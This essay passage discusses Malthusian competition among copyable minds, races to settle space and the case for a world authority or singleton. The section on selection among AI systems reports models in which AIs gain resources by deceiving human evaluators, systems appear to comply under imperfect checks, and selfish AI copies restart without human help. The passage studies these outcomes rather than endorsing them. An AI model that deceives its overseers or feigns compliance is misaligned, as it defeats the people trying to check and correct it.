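Human wages might last longer than in Hanson's scenario if the machines are less like people than ems are. Hanson told MIT IDE that ems would be such close substitutes for people that if they were much better at some jobs, they would probably be better at nearly all. Machines that are very different from people are more likely to leave some jobs that people do better. Current AI is very different from people, but a superintelligence might leave no such jobs.

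## Malthusian competition as an objection to market order

In Hanson's economy of emulations, cheap copying pushes wages down to the cost of running a mind. Hanson offered this as a forecast, but other writers treat the same mechanism as a reason to avoid a market order of copyable minds. They argue that most minds would become poor and, separately, that competition would slowly remove every trait and goal that doesn't help a mind compete, so that later minds would no longer want what earlier ones wanted.

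### Output divided by population

Income per head is output divided by population, so it falls whenever the population grows faster than output. Suppose an economy of software minds produces 1,024 times what its population costs to run. Output doubles every year, but the population can double every day. If it does, income per head roughly halves each day and falls to the cost of running one mind after about ten days. The growth in output delays that point by only about 40 minutes. Even if output doubled every week, the delay would be less than two days.

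After that, a new copy can pay for its computer only if output has grown. The population therefore also doubles once a year, and each copy's income stays equal to its running cost. Economists call this Malthusian. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) traces the idea to Thomas Robert Malthus's 1798 essay on population.

Human incomes have risen far above subsistence since the industrial revolution because output grew faster than population. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi warns that this period may be brief. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per head must eventually stop rising, and population growth could then use up the surplus. Assadi adds that many people who predicted imminent Malthusian disaster were badly wrong. It is unclear from this argument when human population growth would use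 up the surplus, since people take nine months to produce and many years to raise, but AI systems that can be copied easily could multiply without that delay.

The arithmetic describes an average, which can hide large differences. In Hanson's scenario, the owners of land and factories get richer as wages fall. The average falls to running cost only if these owners also spend everything on copies or lose what they own.

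Hanson accepts that most minds would be poor but doesn't think this would make the future bad. He has long argued that most poor people's lives are worth living, and he counts more such lives as a gain. Software living at subsistence need not be hungry or ill, but it would have no savings, so a mind that lost its job could not pay for its computer. Hanson's reply also doesn't address the second claim. If competition changed what minds enjoy, or whether they enjoy anything, the future might not contain the lives he values.

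### How competition could change what minds want

Poverty changes the mix of goals in a population of minds only if the minds differ, their copies inherit the differences, and some kinds leave more copies than others. Suppose two kinds of mind are equally good at their jobs, but one spends a tenth of its time on music. Competition has pushed the rent on a computer up to $1 an hour, exactly what the full-time workers earn. The musical minds earn 90 cents an hour, so they can't pay the rent and they disappear, even though no one objects to music.

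Bostrom described two outcomes of this kind in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one, art, humor, play and love give no economic advantage, and minds that do nothing but work replace those that enjoy themselves. In the other, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized modules that do each mental task more efficiently, until no complete person is left. The economy may still be complex and productive but might contain no conscious being to benefit from it.

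The second outcome depends on whether a mind can be competent without being conscious, which nobody knows. Consciousness may come with any intelligence that can model itself and reflect on its own thoughts. If so, competition could not remove consciousness without also removing the intelligence.

Bostrom concluded that under some conditions only a singleton could prevent such outcomes, by changing the fitness function, which relates a mind's traits to the number of its descendants. If the example has equal numbers of both kinds of mind, a tax of 5 cents an hour on the full-time workers could pay for a 5-cent subsidy to the musical ones, leaving both with 95 cents. But if another territory has no such tax, its workers still earn $1 and can outbid both groups for computers. In his note on singletons, Bostrom says there is no firm reason to suppose that evolutionary pressures will always lead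 in desirable directions.

Assadi calls a world that competition has driven in a direction almost nobody would have chosen an "evolutionary future", whether or not the result is bad. His historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. On this interpretation, which Assadi calls at least plausible, competition overrode what most people would have preferred. The change did not make life permanently worse, since farming societies later produced modern medicine and industry.

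He thinks selection may become stronger if technology stops advancing. Conditions now change so fast that a practice rarely stays advantageous long enough to replace all others. In a stagnant world, the most competitive practices would have time to spread everywhere and could last indefinitely. Competition might also change what the dominant minds value before anyone stops it. Those minds could then choose their future freely, but according to the new values.

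### Trading a value for an advantage

Scott Alexander gave the argument its most general form in the 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, named after an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. He argues that when one competitor gets ahead by giving up something valuable, the others must do the same or fail. Once everyone has given it up, nobody is ahead and the valuable thing is gone.

In one of Alexander's examples, rats settle an island with plenty of food and have time to make art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. A group that gives up art to look for food loses slightly fewer members in each generation, and after many generations no rat makes art. He finds the same pattern in arms races, in sweatshops and in cancer, where cells that copy themselves outcompete the cells that keep the body alive.

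He also names four restraints that keep the world from already being much worse. There may be spare resources. Bodies have physical limits, so even a cruel slave owner gets less work from people who don't eat or sleep. Companies and politicians compete partly by giving people what they want. And people can coordinate, for instance through governments.

Advanced AI could weaken the first three restraints. Copies of an AI system can use up spare resources quickly, and software doesn't tire. The third restraint works only while competitors need people. A coffee plantation can't treat its pickers too badly if they can leave, or let its coffee become too bad if customers can buy another brand. If robots pick the coffee, the plantation doesn't need to attract pickers. If AI systems also make most purchases for their own purposes, the plantation has little reason to please human customers.

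The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, that Alexander had not adequately separated two problems. In an arms race, both sides would rather have fewer weapons, so a reliable agreement would help them both. But some competitors, which Carlsmith calls "locusts", might want growth for its own sake and so have no reason to agree to slow down. Better coordination could solve the first problem, but the second might require the other competitors to restrain the locusts by force.

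Some critics think Alexander is too pessimistic even about ordinary competition. Zvi Mowshowitz (2019), in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, points out that real institutions lose only limited amounts of value. Most governments are somewhat corrupt, for example, but few seize most of their country's wealth. This is good evidence about human institutions, but they all operate under the restraints that AI might weaken. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that the argument seems to assume completely selfish competitors, and that 95 percent selfishness might be enough to change the result. That could be true if the less selfish can recognize and favor each other; otherwise their generosity is another competitive disadvantage, like the time the musical minds spend on music.

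### Owners who don't copy themselves

A mind that owns enough property doesn't need to win the competition for jobs. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and each earn 5 percent a year on their investments. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a fifth of its income on music and friends, so its wealth grows by 4 percent a year. After 200 years the first owner is about seven times as rich as the second, but the second is about 2,500 times as rich as when it started.

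The second owner has lost influence but is still comfortable. It could still pay for music, or for the upkeep of conscious minds that no employer would hire. Carlsmith separates the labor in an economy from the values that direct it and from the things those values protect. Parents can keep their children safe by hiring a security guard, even if they are bad at fighting themselves. Human labor could likewise become uncompetitive while human values still directed the work. *Moloch*, a reply to Alexander, describes such a future, in which humans and humanlike emulations own the capital and modified emulations without consciousness do the work. It would take only a little coordination.

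This is a strong reply to the claim that free copying leaves everyone poor, but a weaker one to the claim about values, because the first owner's share of the world keeps growing. If property rules eventually depend on who has the most power, the second owner may find that others have changed them.

### Patient competitors

Competition may favor patience rather than any particular goal. A mind that loves music can reinvest everything until it is safe from rivals, exactly as a mind that cares only about growth would, and then spend its wealth on music. The first argument of this kind that Assadi knows of is Carl Shulman's from 2012, which he says the AI researcher Paul Christiano elaborated in 2013. Christiano later used the term "strategy-stealing" for the assumption that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do.

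AI could make it easier to keep the same goals over long periods. Human values often change because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AI need not age, and it could store its goals with error correction or restore an earlier version of itself if they drifted. A patient AI could therefore expect to want the same things when it spent its savings.

But Carlsmith lists several ways in which good values could still be a handicap. An honest agent may refuse to lie or steal, and an agent that cares about humans has to protect their fragile bodies. An agent that worries about its successors' goals has to use resources to keep those goals stable, and one that thinks carefully before acting may be slower. Even a small handicap adds up, as the example of the two owners shows. Patience also helps only if the competition ends. If it never becomes safe to stop reinvesting, an agent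 that values music will make no more of it than one that doesn't.

### Agreements to limit copying

Minds could also agree not to make too many copies. Assadi describes a similar agreement among fishers in Alanya, Turkey, in the 1970s. To prevent overfishing, they limited the number of licenses and divided the fishing area into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a spot and moved one place over every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves.

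Copying is harder to control because a few holdouts can quickly outnumber everyone else. If 99 percent of minds agree to stop copying and the other 1 percent double every day, the holdouts form a majority within a week. But the holdouts need computers, so they can't grow if the signers own nearly all of them and refuse to rent them out for extra copies. The agreement then depends on the signers keeping control of their hardware.

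Rivals might build machines together to enforce such an agreement, but each would need to be sure the other hadn't corrupted them. In 2015, a programming contest asked for software that seemed to check honestly whether an object was a nuclear weapon but secretly gave false results. Experts who inspected the winning program judged it harmless, yet it could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon. A state could use it to get credit for dismantling fakes. Assadi notes a suggestion that the trick might not have worked in a programming language that allows formal proofs, though even a correct proof doesn't guarantee that both sides understand what the software will do.

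### Who would enforce the property

The replies about owners and agreements both depend on reliable enforcement. Patient agents also need it, at least to protect their savings, unless they can defend themselves. Hanson's view that poor lives can be good doesn't depend on enforcement, although a poor mind may have a worse life if others can steal its earnings.

A single authority, a group of powers acting together, or the owners' own defenses could protect property. These correspond to the three conditions that Assadi thinks could prevent an evolutionary future.

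- **World government:** an authority bans practices that are advantageous but unwanted, and nobody outside its reach can profit from them.
- **Strong multilateral coordination:** independent powers hold each other to common limits, as states did when they restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
- **Strong defensive advantage:** a group can ignore its competitors without being conquered. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands could keep their way of life as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them.

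Each condition makes choice possible but doesn't guarantee it. A world government might choose badly, or it might last a million years and then break up into rival states, leaving most of the future to competition. Coalitions can collapse, and an island's defenses stop working once someone invents a ship that can get past them.

Property may not be secure when several states enforce it without strong coordination, because competition between them can undo the protection each one offers. Suppose one state protects idle owners, while its neighbor confiscates the wealth of its own idle owners and spends it on factories and soldiers. The neighbor may grow faster, eventually conquer the first state, and seize the property it protected.

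Assadi turns the conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. The bound is the product of three probabilities: that there is no world government, that there is no strong coordination given no world government, and that there is no strong defensive advantage given neither world government nor strong coordination. Someone who estimates these at 60, 50 and 50 percent should assign an evolutionary future a probability of at least 15 percent, assuming that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems.

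He gives no estimate of his own but concludes that only someone very confident about the future could dismiss the possibility. To get the bound below 1 percent, a person must think each condition has about a 78 percent chance of holding even if the earlier ones have failed. That may be too optimistic, because a world that could not coordinate well enough to form a government might also fail at looser kinds of coordination. The bound also assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail, so it would be too high if competition sometimes happened to favor what people would have chosen anyway.

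### Selection among AI systems

Recent experiments and models test parts of the argument on AI. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put groups of 20 AI agents in a market for answers to arithmetic problems. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one and gave it a rewritten copy of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable agents.

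In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. In the other, errors carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. An agent that wrote about 309 tokens, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and was bankrupt after five rounds. Agents that wrote less survived longer, and one surviving set of instructions began "You are a silent calculator", but the model usually needs to write out its working to get such problems right.

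The agents didn't know how the market paid them and got no feedback, so none of them could have planned this. Accuracy did not fall when Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random instead, so the rewriting alone was not responsible. This is a small, clear case of competition destroying something valuable because it was costly and nobody paid for it. Customers who checked the answers would not have kept paying for wrong ones, so the danger is greatest where customers can't or don't check.

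Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AIs that design their own successors while humans decide which of them get computing power. If deceiving the human evaluators brings an AI more resources than its ability alone would, selection favors both ability and deception. Harris suggests basing the decision on objective tests instead of human judgment. That would remove the reward for fooling people, but it would not protect qualities the tests don't measure. Pilgrim and colleagues' price per token was also objective, and it still selected for useless answers.

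*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats domination as less of a concern, because wild animals evolved to compete for resources, whereas people select AI systems for being useful. Selection for usefulness makes the systems more likely to flatter their users than to fight them. This describes the pressure on present chatbots well, but it holds only as long as people decide which systems to copy.

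*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what happens as that changes. In the model, some copies of an AI spend resources on helping humans, while others spend everything on making more copies. Helping slows growth, but a shared failure can hit all of an AI's copies at once, and people may then choose to restore the helpful ones. Selection can therefore favor a mixture of the two kinds.

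Suppose an AI runs selfish and helpful copies of itself. In nine years out of ten, the selfish copies double in number and the helpful ones grow by half. In the other year, a failure shuts down every copy, and people restore only the helpful ones. An AI with only selfish copies dies out the first time this happens. Long-run growth is fastest when 40 percent of the copies are helpful. But if about 31 percent of the selfish copies can restart without human help, growth is fastest with no helpful copies.

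Lo and Zhao find such a threshold in their model, along with a minimum accuracy with which people must identify the helpful systems. Selection may favor some helpfulness, but too little for humans to survive. Strict human control doesn't reliably solve the problem, because harsh penalties combined with imperfect checks can favor systems that only appear to comply. People may also check too little, because checking takes effort and its benefits go to everyone, which gives each person a reason to leave it to others.

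## The race to settle space and the cosmic commons

Owners can stay out of a competition only if something protects what they own. Nobody owns the stars yet, and a claim to one may be hard to enforce when the nearest authority is many light-years away. The unclaimed matter and energy of space are therefore a commons, open to whoever arrives first. If several powers race to claim these resources, they may use up much of them in the process.

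Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) gave this idea its best-known mathematical form. He was writing about the search for alien civilizations, where astronomers had mostly relied on intuition about how societies behave. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for example, had reasoned that only peaceful societies last long enough to settle the galaxy. Hanson asked which behavior would remain at the edge of a long expansion, whatever most settlers wanted.

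### The growth factor

In the model, "seeds" fly between "oases" such as stars. A seed lands and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. Hanson thought such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. The model assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, that each colony can act independently, and that the expansion lasts long enough for selection to determine who is at the front. It also assumes that technology has stopped improving and is the same for everyone.

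The central quantity is the growth factor G, the number of surviving seeds that one colony can expect to deliver to the next region:

G = R / (C × A)

R is the resources a colony has left at launch after building its launching equipment. C is the amount of resources needed to make one seed. A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the trip. Colonists at the front choose how long to grow, how far to send their seeds, and how fast and how sturdy to make them. The winners are those who cover the most distance per unit of time spent growing and flying, while keeping G at 1 or more.

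Suppose a colony grows for 100 years, until it can launch 1,000 seeds. They fly 50 light-years at half the speed of light, which takes another 100 years, and one in 1,000 survives. G is then exactly 1, and the front advances 50 light-years every 200 years, a quarter of the speed of light.

If one seed in 500 survives, G is 2. If the colony could already build 500 seeds after 90 years, it could launch then and still replace itself. Its descendants would advance at about 26 percent of light speed and leave the others behind. Whenever G is above 1 at the front, some lineage can go faster by launching earlier, and a lineage with G below 1 dies out. At a stable front G must therefore equal 1, which means that however large the growth at the oases, so many seeds die between them that on average only one of a colony's seeds founds a new colony.

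### Hardy seeds and hurried stragglers

This waste of seeds makes hardiness extremely valuable. Suppose the danger per light-year is constant and only one seed in a trillion survives the trip. Halving the danger has the same effect on survival as halving the distance, so it raises the chance to one in a million, the square root of one in a trillion. A colony would therefore spend up to a million times as much on each seed to make it twice as hardy. Doubling hardiness again would raise the chance to one in a thousand, so a thousand of those seeds would be worth as much as the original trillion.

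Hanson also found that if the danger is constant, colonists at the front don't launch until their local growth begins to slow. While their colony's resources are growing ever faster, they gain more by waiting than by leaving. If the first settlers already behaved like the colonists that selection would later favor, they would stay in our solar system until its long trend toward faster growth had reversed.

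Small accidents gradually make most lineages fall behind. Later arrivals find more of the good oases taken, so they consider poorer kinds, and each generation stays longer before it launches. But they won't accept growth below a certain rate. If a launch has slowed growth at home, the colonists who remain after most of the seeds have left will want to follow as soon as possible. In this model they inherit the values of ancestors who won by rushing, so they don't settle down to build a lasting civilization.

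### What the fire leaves

Hanson's paper describes a race that burns mainly the resources that can support rapid growth, though people often cite it as a prediction that nearly everything would burn. He compares the settlers to a wildfire that turns "most easy kindling" to ash but leaves slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched. A colony that has to keep up with the front can't benefit from a project that takes too long to yield resources, such as extracting much of a star's mass.

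Leftover resources mattered to Hanson because he wanted to know whether an alien expansion could already have passed through our region. Astronomers see huge amounts of unused starlight, gas and dust. One survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 percent of each star's light. An expansion that consumed everything would not fit this observation, but one that took only the most easily used resources might.

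How much colonists racing through space would use up before moving on depends on their technology. Hanson supposed that collecting most of a star's light would take too long. In later work on intergalactic travel, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated that self-copying machines could take Mercury apart and surround the sun with solar collectors in about 31 years. If they are right, the colonists would use most of each star's light too, and would leave much less behind.

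The empty sky is also weak evidence for the model. Hanson noted that what astronomers see is unsurprising if hardly any star system ever starts an expansion. He offered predictions that could distinguish the two explanations: a visible wall of activity at some distance, a local shortage of resources that allow fast growth, and the remains of mines, launchers and failed seeds.

He listed other weaknesses. A second, slower wave of settlers with different values might follow and use what the first one left. If it moved at less than 79 percent of the first wave's speed, it would cover less than half the volume, but a faster one could change the results. The model also mostly ignores clumps of dust, changes in values behind the front, and "property rights and other forms of coordination among colonies". One of its simplifications breaks down if colonists don't mind risk and the danger per light-year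 is exactly constant. Every seed then does better by flying on to a less crowded place, so no seed ever lands.

### The frontier in a million years

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson applied the model to our descendants a million years from now and added stricter assumptions: neighboring oases gain little by working together, invading an occupied one costs more than it yields, and no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage. He gave at least a 5 percent chance that the full set of assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants, a modest claim compared with treating the scenario as the default future of uncoordinated expansion, as people sometimes do.

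Colonies at this frontier live at subsistence, like wild plants and animals and most people in history. They devote almost no resources to luxuries and neglect what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. Colonies that fall behind take risks, because only a risky speed might return them to the front. Very intense competition could also favor small-scale cooperation. Related colonies might form a "thread" through space, keep outsiders out, and avoid sending two seeds to the same star.

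The 2008 chapter gives a more hopeful picture of the regions behind the front. If a few colonists at oases far behind it give up the chase and stay, they divert so little from the race that selection acts against them only weakly. They can develop their own oasis, send seeds to abandoned neighbors, and soon fill the whole region. Because defenders have the advantage, these colonists can then hold it indefinitely. The character of most settled space would depend on their habits, which Hanson thought might be fairly arbitrary.

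### Locusts and Eudaimonians

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that settlers who value more than expansion need not fall far behind those who value only expansion. He imagined two neighboring civilizations that begin to expand at about the same time. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, but they can spread at almost full speed first and create those lives after they have reached the most distant galaxies they can.

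A seed has to carry an AI, star maps and extensive technical knowledge anyway. An instruction to create good lives later might add a billionth to its stored data. Data is only a small part of the seed's mass, so the instruction might slow the seed by a trillionth. While the Locusts traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, or about four days at the speed of light. Accidents along the way would affect the race much more.

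If space went on forever, even this tiny handicap would eventually decide the race. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends after a few billion light-years. Error correction would also keep most Eudaimonians from turning into Locusts on the way.

This is a good answer to the fear that a race would eliminate every value except speed, but it does less to show that the race would waste little. Shulman accepted that the Eudaimonians would at first burn resources for speed as the Locusts do, wherever that gave them a noticeable advantage. They would cut back when few unclaimed places remained, and would have no reason to burn the last ones. Commenters added that the plan takes foresight and self-control, though these may be easier to program into a probe than to find in a person.

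### Flying straight to other galaxies

Selection needs many generations. Crossing a billion light-years in hops of 50 light-years takes 20 million of them. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, replied to Hanson that a civilization could skip nearly all of these generations by launching probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe would build a new launch site on arrival and send probes to the surrounding stars. Two or three stages would be enough to reach every star that could ever be reached from here.

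Their probe carries a 30-gram payload that can copy itself. The fastest version travels at 99 percent of light speed and uses an antimatter rocket to slow down. About 4.13 billion galaxies are within range at that speed, and sending 40 probes to each should ensure that one gets through. If collectors around the sun turned a third of its light into useful energy, they would need about two and a half hours to power the launch of all 165 billion probes. The six hours in the title are for a slower, fusion-powered version that reaches 762 million galaxies. If the payload weighed 500 tons, the antimatter launches would take 4,390 years, which is still far less time than the flights.

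Armstrong and Sandberg think that so few generations would leave little opportunity for values to drift toward reckless expansion. They also think a central authority would find such a settlement easier to control. Both points count against Hanson's scenario, but they depend on probes surviving the trip, and at 99 percent of light speed a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe.

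The number of probes needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated 31 probes for a distant galaxy and rounded up to 40. With ten times as much dangerous dust, their formula gives about 700 trillion. They name dust and rocket efficiency as the two weakest parts of the design, and say that ten times as many large particles could make it hard to leave our local group of galaxies. Settlers would then have to travel in shorter hops, as they do in Hanson's model.

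Direct launch may also lose to a design one critic imagined, a probe that gathers matter and copies itself in flight so that it reaches every part of a galaxy at nearly the same time. An ordinary probe that lands 10,000 years earlier can reach only the stars within 10,000 light-years before the rival arrives, and a galaxy like ours is about 100,000 light-years across. This would bring back a race to burn fuel on the way. But it is doubtful that the design would be faster, because bringing each piece of matter up to the probe's speed takes a huge amount of energy.

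### What extra speed costs

The energy needed to accelerate an object rises steeply as it approaches the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where m is its mass, v is its speed, c is the speed of light, and γ is 1 divided by the square root of 1 − v²/c². Increasing the speed by 10 percent, from 0.9c to 0.99c, raises γ from 2.29 to 7.09 and multiplies the kinetic energy by about 4.7, from 1.29mc² to 6.09mc².

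| Speed, as a share of light speed | Kinetic energy, in units of mc² | Time to travel a million light-years | Time saved compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 1,111,111 years | |
| 0.99 | 6.09 | 1,010,101 years | 101,010 years |
| 0.999 | 21.4 | 1,001,001 years | 9,100 years |
| 0.9999 | 69.7 | 1,000,100 years | 901 years |

Both sides can use these figures. Each further step in speed takes more than three times as much energy and saves about a tenth as much time, so a settler without rivals would soon stop spending energy to go faster. But if the first arrival gets the whole galaxy, a lead of 901 years is as good as a lead of 100,000. Two rivals might then keep using more energy to outrun each other until something else stops them.

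Faster probes also need more fuel to stop at their destination. According to Armstrong and Sandberg, an antimatter-powered probe carrying a 30-gram payload would need a mass of 0.2 kilograms to brake from 80 percent of light speed and 3.2 kilograms to brake from 99 percent. A fusion-powered probe would need a mass of more than a billion tons to brake from 99 percent.

In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) looked for the point where more energy stops helping in a race to settle space. The thin gas between the stars hits a fast probe like a beam of protons. A cube one meter across would heat to the melting point of iron at about 99.7 percent of light speed, while a long thin cylinder could go somewhat faster. Dust sets another speed limit, which is higher for heavier probes. Once both sides reach the limit, neither can get ahead by using more energy.

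Below the limit, the richer of two groups that start from the same place wins, because it can send the same probes to the same targets at higher speed. A poorer group can still win by surprise, or by collecting resources nearby before it goes far. In one of Sandberg's examples, a rich group flies straight to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A rival that starts with much slower probes spends some years gathering material from neighboring stars, then makes a faster trip and arrives after 214 years.

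Burning nearby stars for speed can be worthwhile, as Hanson supposed, but Sandberg found that it would use only a small part of the material a group could reach. Even for a γ of 100 million, a speed far beyond any likely limit, the group would have to harvest a region only 464 times as wide as for a γ of 2. If the smaller harvest took the material within 5 light-years, the larger one would take it within about 2,300 light-years, a small part of one galaxy.

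Sandberg allowed two exceptions. Settlers might need vast numbers of probes because most fail on the way, or rivals whose probes already travel at the speed limit might keep launching more to improve their odds of landing first. The second exception leaves room for Hanson's argument, because rivals can waste resources on extra probes even when they can no longer gain by going faster.

### How much rivals would burn

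Wei Dai defended the pessimistic view in a recent online exchange. He objected that Christiano's "strategy-stealing" assumption, that good agents can copy their rivals' strategies, holds only if one side's gain is always the other's loss. That condition fails when rivals burn the commons or go to war, because both sides are hurt.

To show the difference, Dai described a game that at most one of two players can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and no winner at 0. The first player also values the second's victory at 2, while the second values the first's at 0. The first player may press a button that gives it a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance that nobody wins. If it declines, the second may press a button that gives it the same odds. If both decline, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

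The second player would press the button, because 60 percent of 3 is more than 50 percent of 3. The first can therefore expect 1.2 from declining and 1.8 from pressing, but it gets 2 by surrendering at once, so it surrenders. The player that cares about more than its own victory loses even though nobody presses the button. In a race for space, a civilization willing to risk ruining everything might likewise be able to force one that isn't to surrender.

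The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that rivals who failed to agree would still burn only a small share of their resources, because a small share is already enough to launch an enormous number of probes at nearly the highest possible speed. He said he wasn't very confident and hadn't studied it seriously. Dai answered with an AI-written argument that settlers would have to use almost all their matter to gain speed. Another participant replied that adding another nine to a speed like 0.999 of light speed soon stops mattering, and that by the time anyone has harvested the matter in the middle, the frontier of settlement will be far away. Dai accepted that the AI-written argument had not been conclusive and made a new one about sending more ships instead of faster ones.

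He also offered a small model in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each decides how much of its half to burn, and its share of the new galaxy equals its share of the total burning. If each burns a quarter of a galaxy, neither can gain by burning a little more or less. Each then loses half of what it owned and gets half of the second galaxy, which they could have split the same way without burning anything. With ten owners instead of two, each burns 90 percent of its holdings under the same rule.

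How much the players burn depends on how much extra effort improves their odds. Dai's rule assumes that doubling your effort doubles your odds against a rival. If the odds instead depend on the tenth root of effort, doubling it improves them by just 7 percent, and each of the two players burns 5 percent of its half. If the odds depend on the square of effort, each burns its entire half. Greenblatt and Dai in effect disagree about which of these is closer to real space travel. Sandberg's speed limits suggest a less wasteful race, but if each extra probe adds the same chance of winning as the last, Dai's rule may describe the contest well.

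### A race without owners

A market order would let the players in Dai's model easily avoid the waste of racing. If they could divide the second galaxy by an enforceable contract, each would have a whole galaxy's worth of resources instead of three-quarters. They could also bid for the second galaxy, and the winner's payment, unlike fuel burned in a race, would go to somebody who could still use it. The waste arises because the first to reach an oasis takes it without paying anyone.

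The 1998 model therefore describes competition without property rights, and it counts against a market order only if nobody can enforce such rights across space. Distance makes enforcement hard. According to an essay in Nautilus, any cosmic government would probably respond too slowly, like police who show up three weeks after a robbery. The real delay would be far longer, because an authority 1,000 light-years away would learn of a theft after 1,000 years and need at least another 1,000 to send help.

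Settled places might not need outside protection. In Hanson's 2008 chapter, even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with fewer resources than an invader would need. Sandberg assumes that owners could destroy their resources sooner than surrender them, so an invader would end up with a loss. If either is right, neighbors could own what they have settled and trade with each other, at least in information, without a police force. But nobody owns the unsettled space ahead of them.

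Rules for that space would have to come early. Hanson thought that while the region around Earth is growing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who breaks away. As its growth slows, reprisals get harder, and once enough different colonists are far enough away and moving fast, the center can no longer influence them with threats or rewards. Sandberg likewise warns that settlers who lose contact before they have good ground rules could waste a great deal, though he thinks the travel itself takes few resources.

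In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects a world government to anticipate this and either ban independent colonies or try to control them tightly. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group could send "police probes" ahead to most of the reachable universe, where they would wait unobtrusively and stop unauthorized settlement. The same probes could instead guard property claims and let the owners trade, but whoever wrote their instructions would hold the final power.

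## A central authority with a market inside it

A singleton can contain a market if one authority enforces a few rules, such as property rights, limits on violence and the terms for claiming a star, and owners with different goals settle everything else by trade. Police probes that guard property claims are one example, and several writers have proposed similar arrangements for both Earth and space.

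### Who holds the root account

One version is Bostrom's superintelligent enforcer, which its subjects would hardly notice. He warned against assuming it would share the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their own powers. It might even increase the variety among its subjects if that served its goals.

In his reply to Hanson's *Total Tech Wars* (2008), Yudkowsky compared another version of this arrangement to a computer's operating system. On many computers, a "root" account can change anything, while ordinary accounts can run programs but can't change other people's files. Yudkowsky imagined a galactic operating system whose root account obeys an 80 percent majority of the population. He also mentioned a central system of property rights that could replace the race for the stars with an auction of the universe to the highest bidder.

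If voters can copy themselves, a small faction could soon outvote everyone else under majority rule. The research organization Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) raises the same problem for countries, which could multiply their digital citizens to take over a world government. It suggests giving each country a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries don't get far more influence per person than large ones. But fixed shares gradually stop matching the population. If one country's population grows tenfold, each of its citizens ends up with a tenth of the original influence.

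### What one authority could prevent

Bostrom lists four problems that a world with many independent powers may be unable to solve. Arms races waste resources even when they don't end in war, and future weapons could cause extinction. A race to settle space could use up the shared resources there. A single state or small elite could gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. Evolution could produce a population of minds that almost nobody today would want.

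Bostrom argues that a singleton set up to prevent a takeover could share the benefits more fairly than one that the winner of a takeover creates. This would be a reason to set one up beforehand, even though a takeover might also produce a singleton.

These problems need different amounts of authority. To stop an arms race, the central authority has to inspect weapons and be strong enough to confiscate them. An auction of star systems could end the race for space. But an authority that only protects property would also protect very unequal fortunes, and it would do nothing for minds that lose their jobs because they spend time on music. Changing the course of evolution takes taxes, subsidies or limits on copying, so a singleton that solved all four problems would have to do much more than keep the peace.

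### What one authority could ruin

When a state turns bad, its rivals may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and better technology may reach it from abroad. Reformers can also point to more successful countries. None of this would help under a bad singleton, and the whole civilization would go bad with it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping many different societies within its territory, but if it later turned bad, it could abolish them.

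Bostrom also warns that the extra bureaucracy might outweigh the gains from coordination, and that creating a singleton by force is dangerous while others can still resist. *The Singleton Paradox*, an article on military affairs, describes a possible war between those who have an AI singleton and those still trying to build one. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent a singleton can be dangerous too. A singleton's mistakes might also last forever if surveillance and mind control let it suppress every internal challenge.

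Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* adds that the more power an office has, the harder people with bad intentions will compete for it. Even well-meaning officials could be vulnerable to extortion. A world government armed with nuclear weapons might also use them if its existence seemed at risk, and the disaster would then affect everyone.

In the 2008 discussion, a commenter feared that any absolute power would end in tyranny. Yudkowsky answered that the saying that power corrupts describes humans, and that a well-designed AI would not develop this weakness by itself. He saw building such an AI and trusting the people who set it up as much harder problems. His answer is more convincing for a machine whose designers specify its goals directly than for one that learns from human writing and might pick up human attitudes to power.

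### Whether neighbors could do the enforcing

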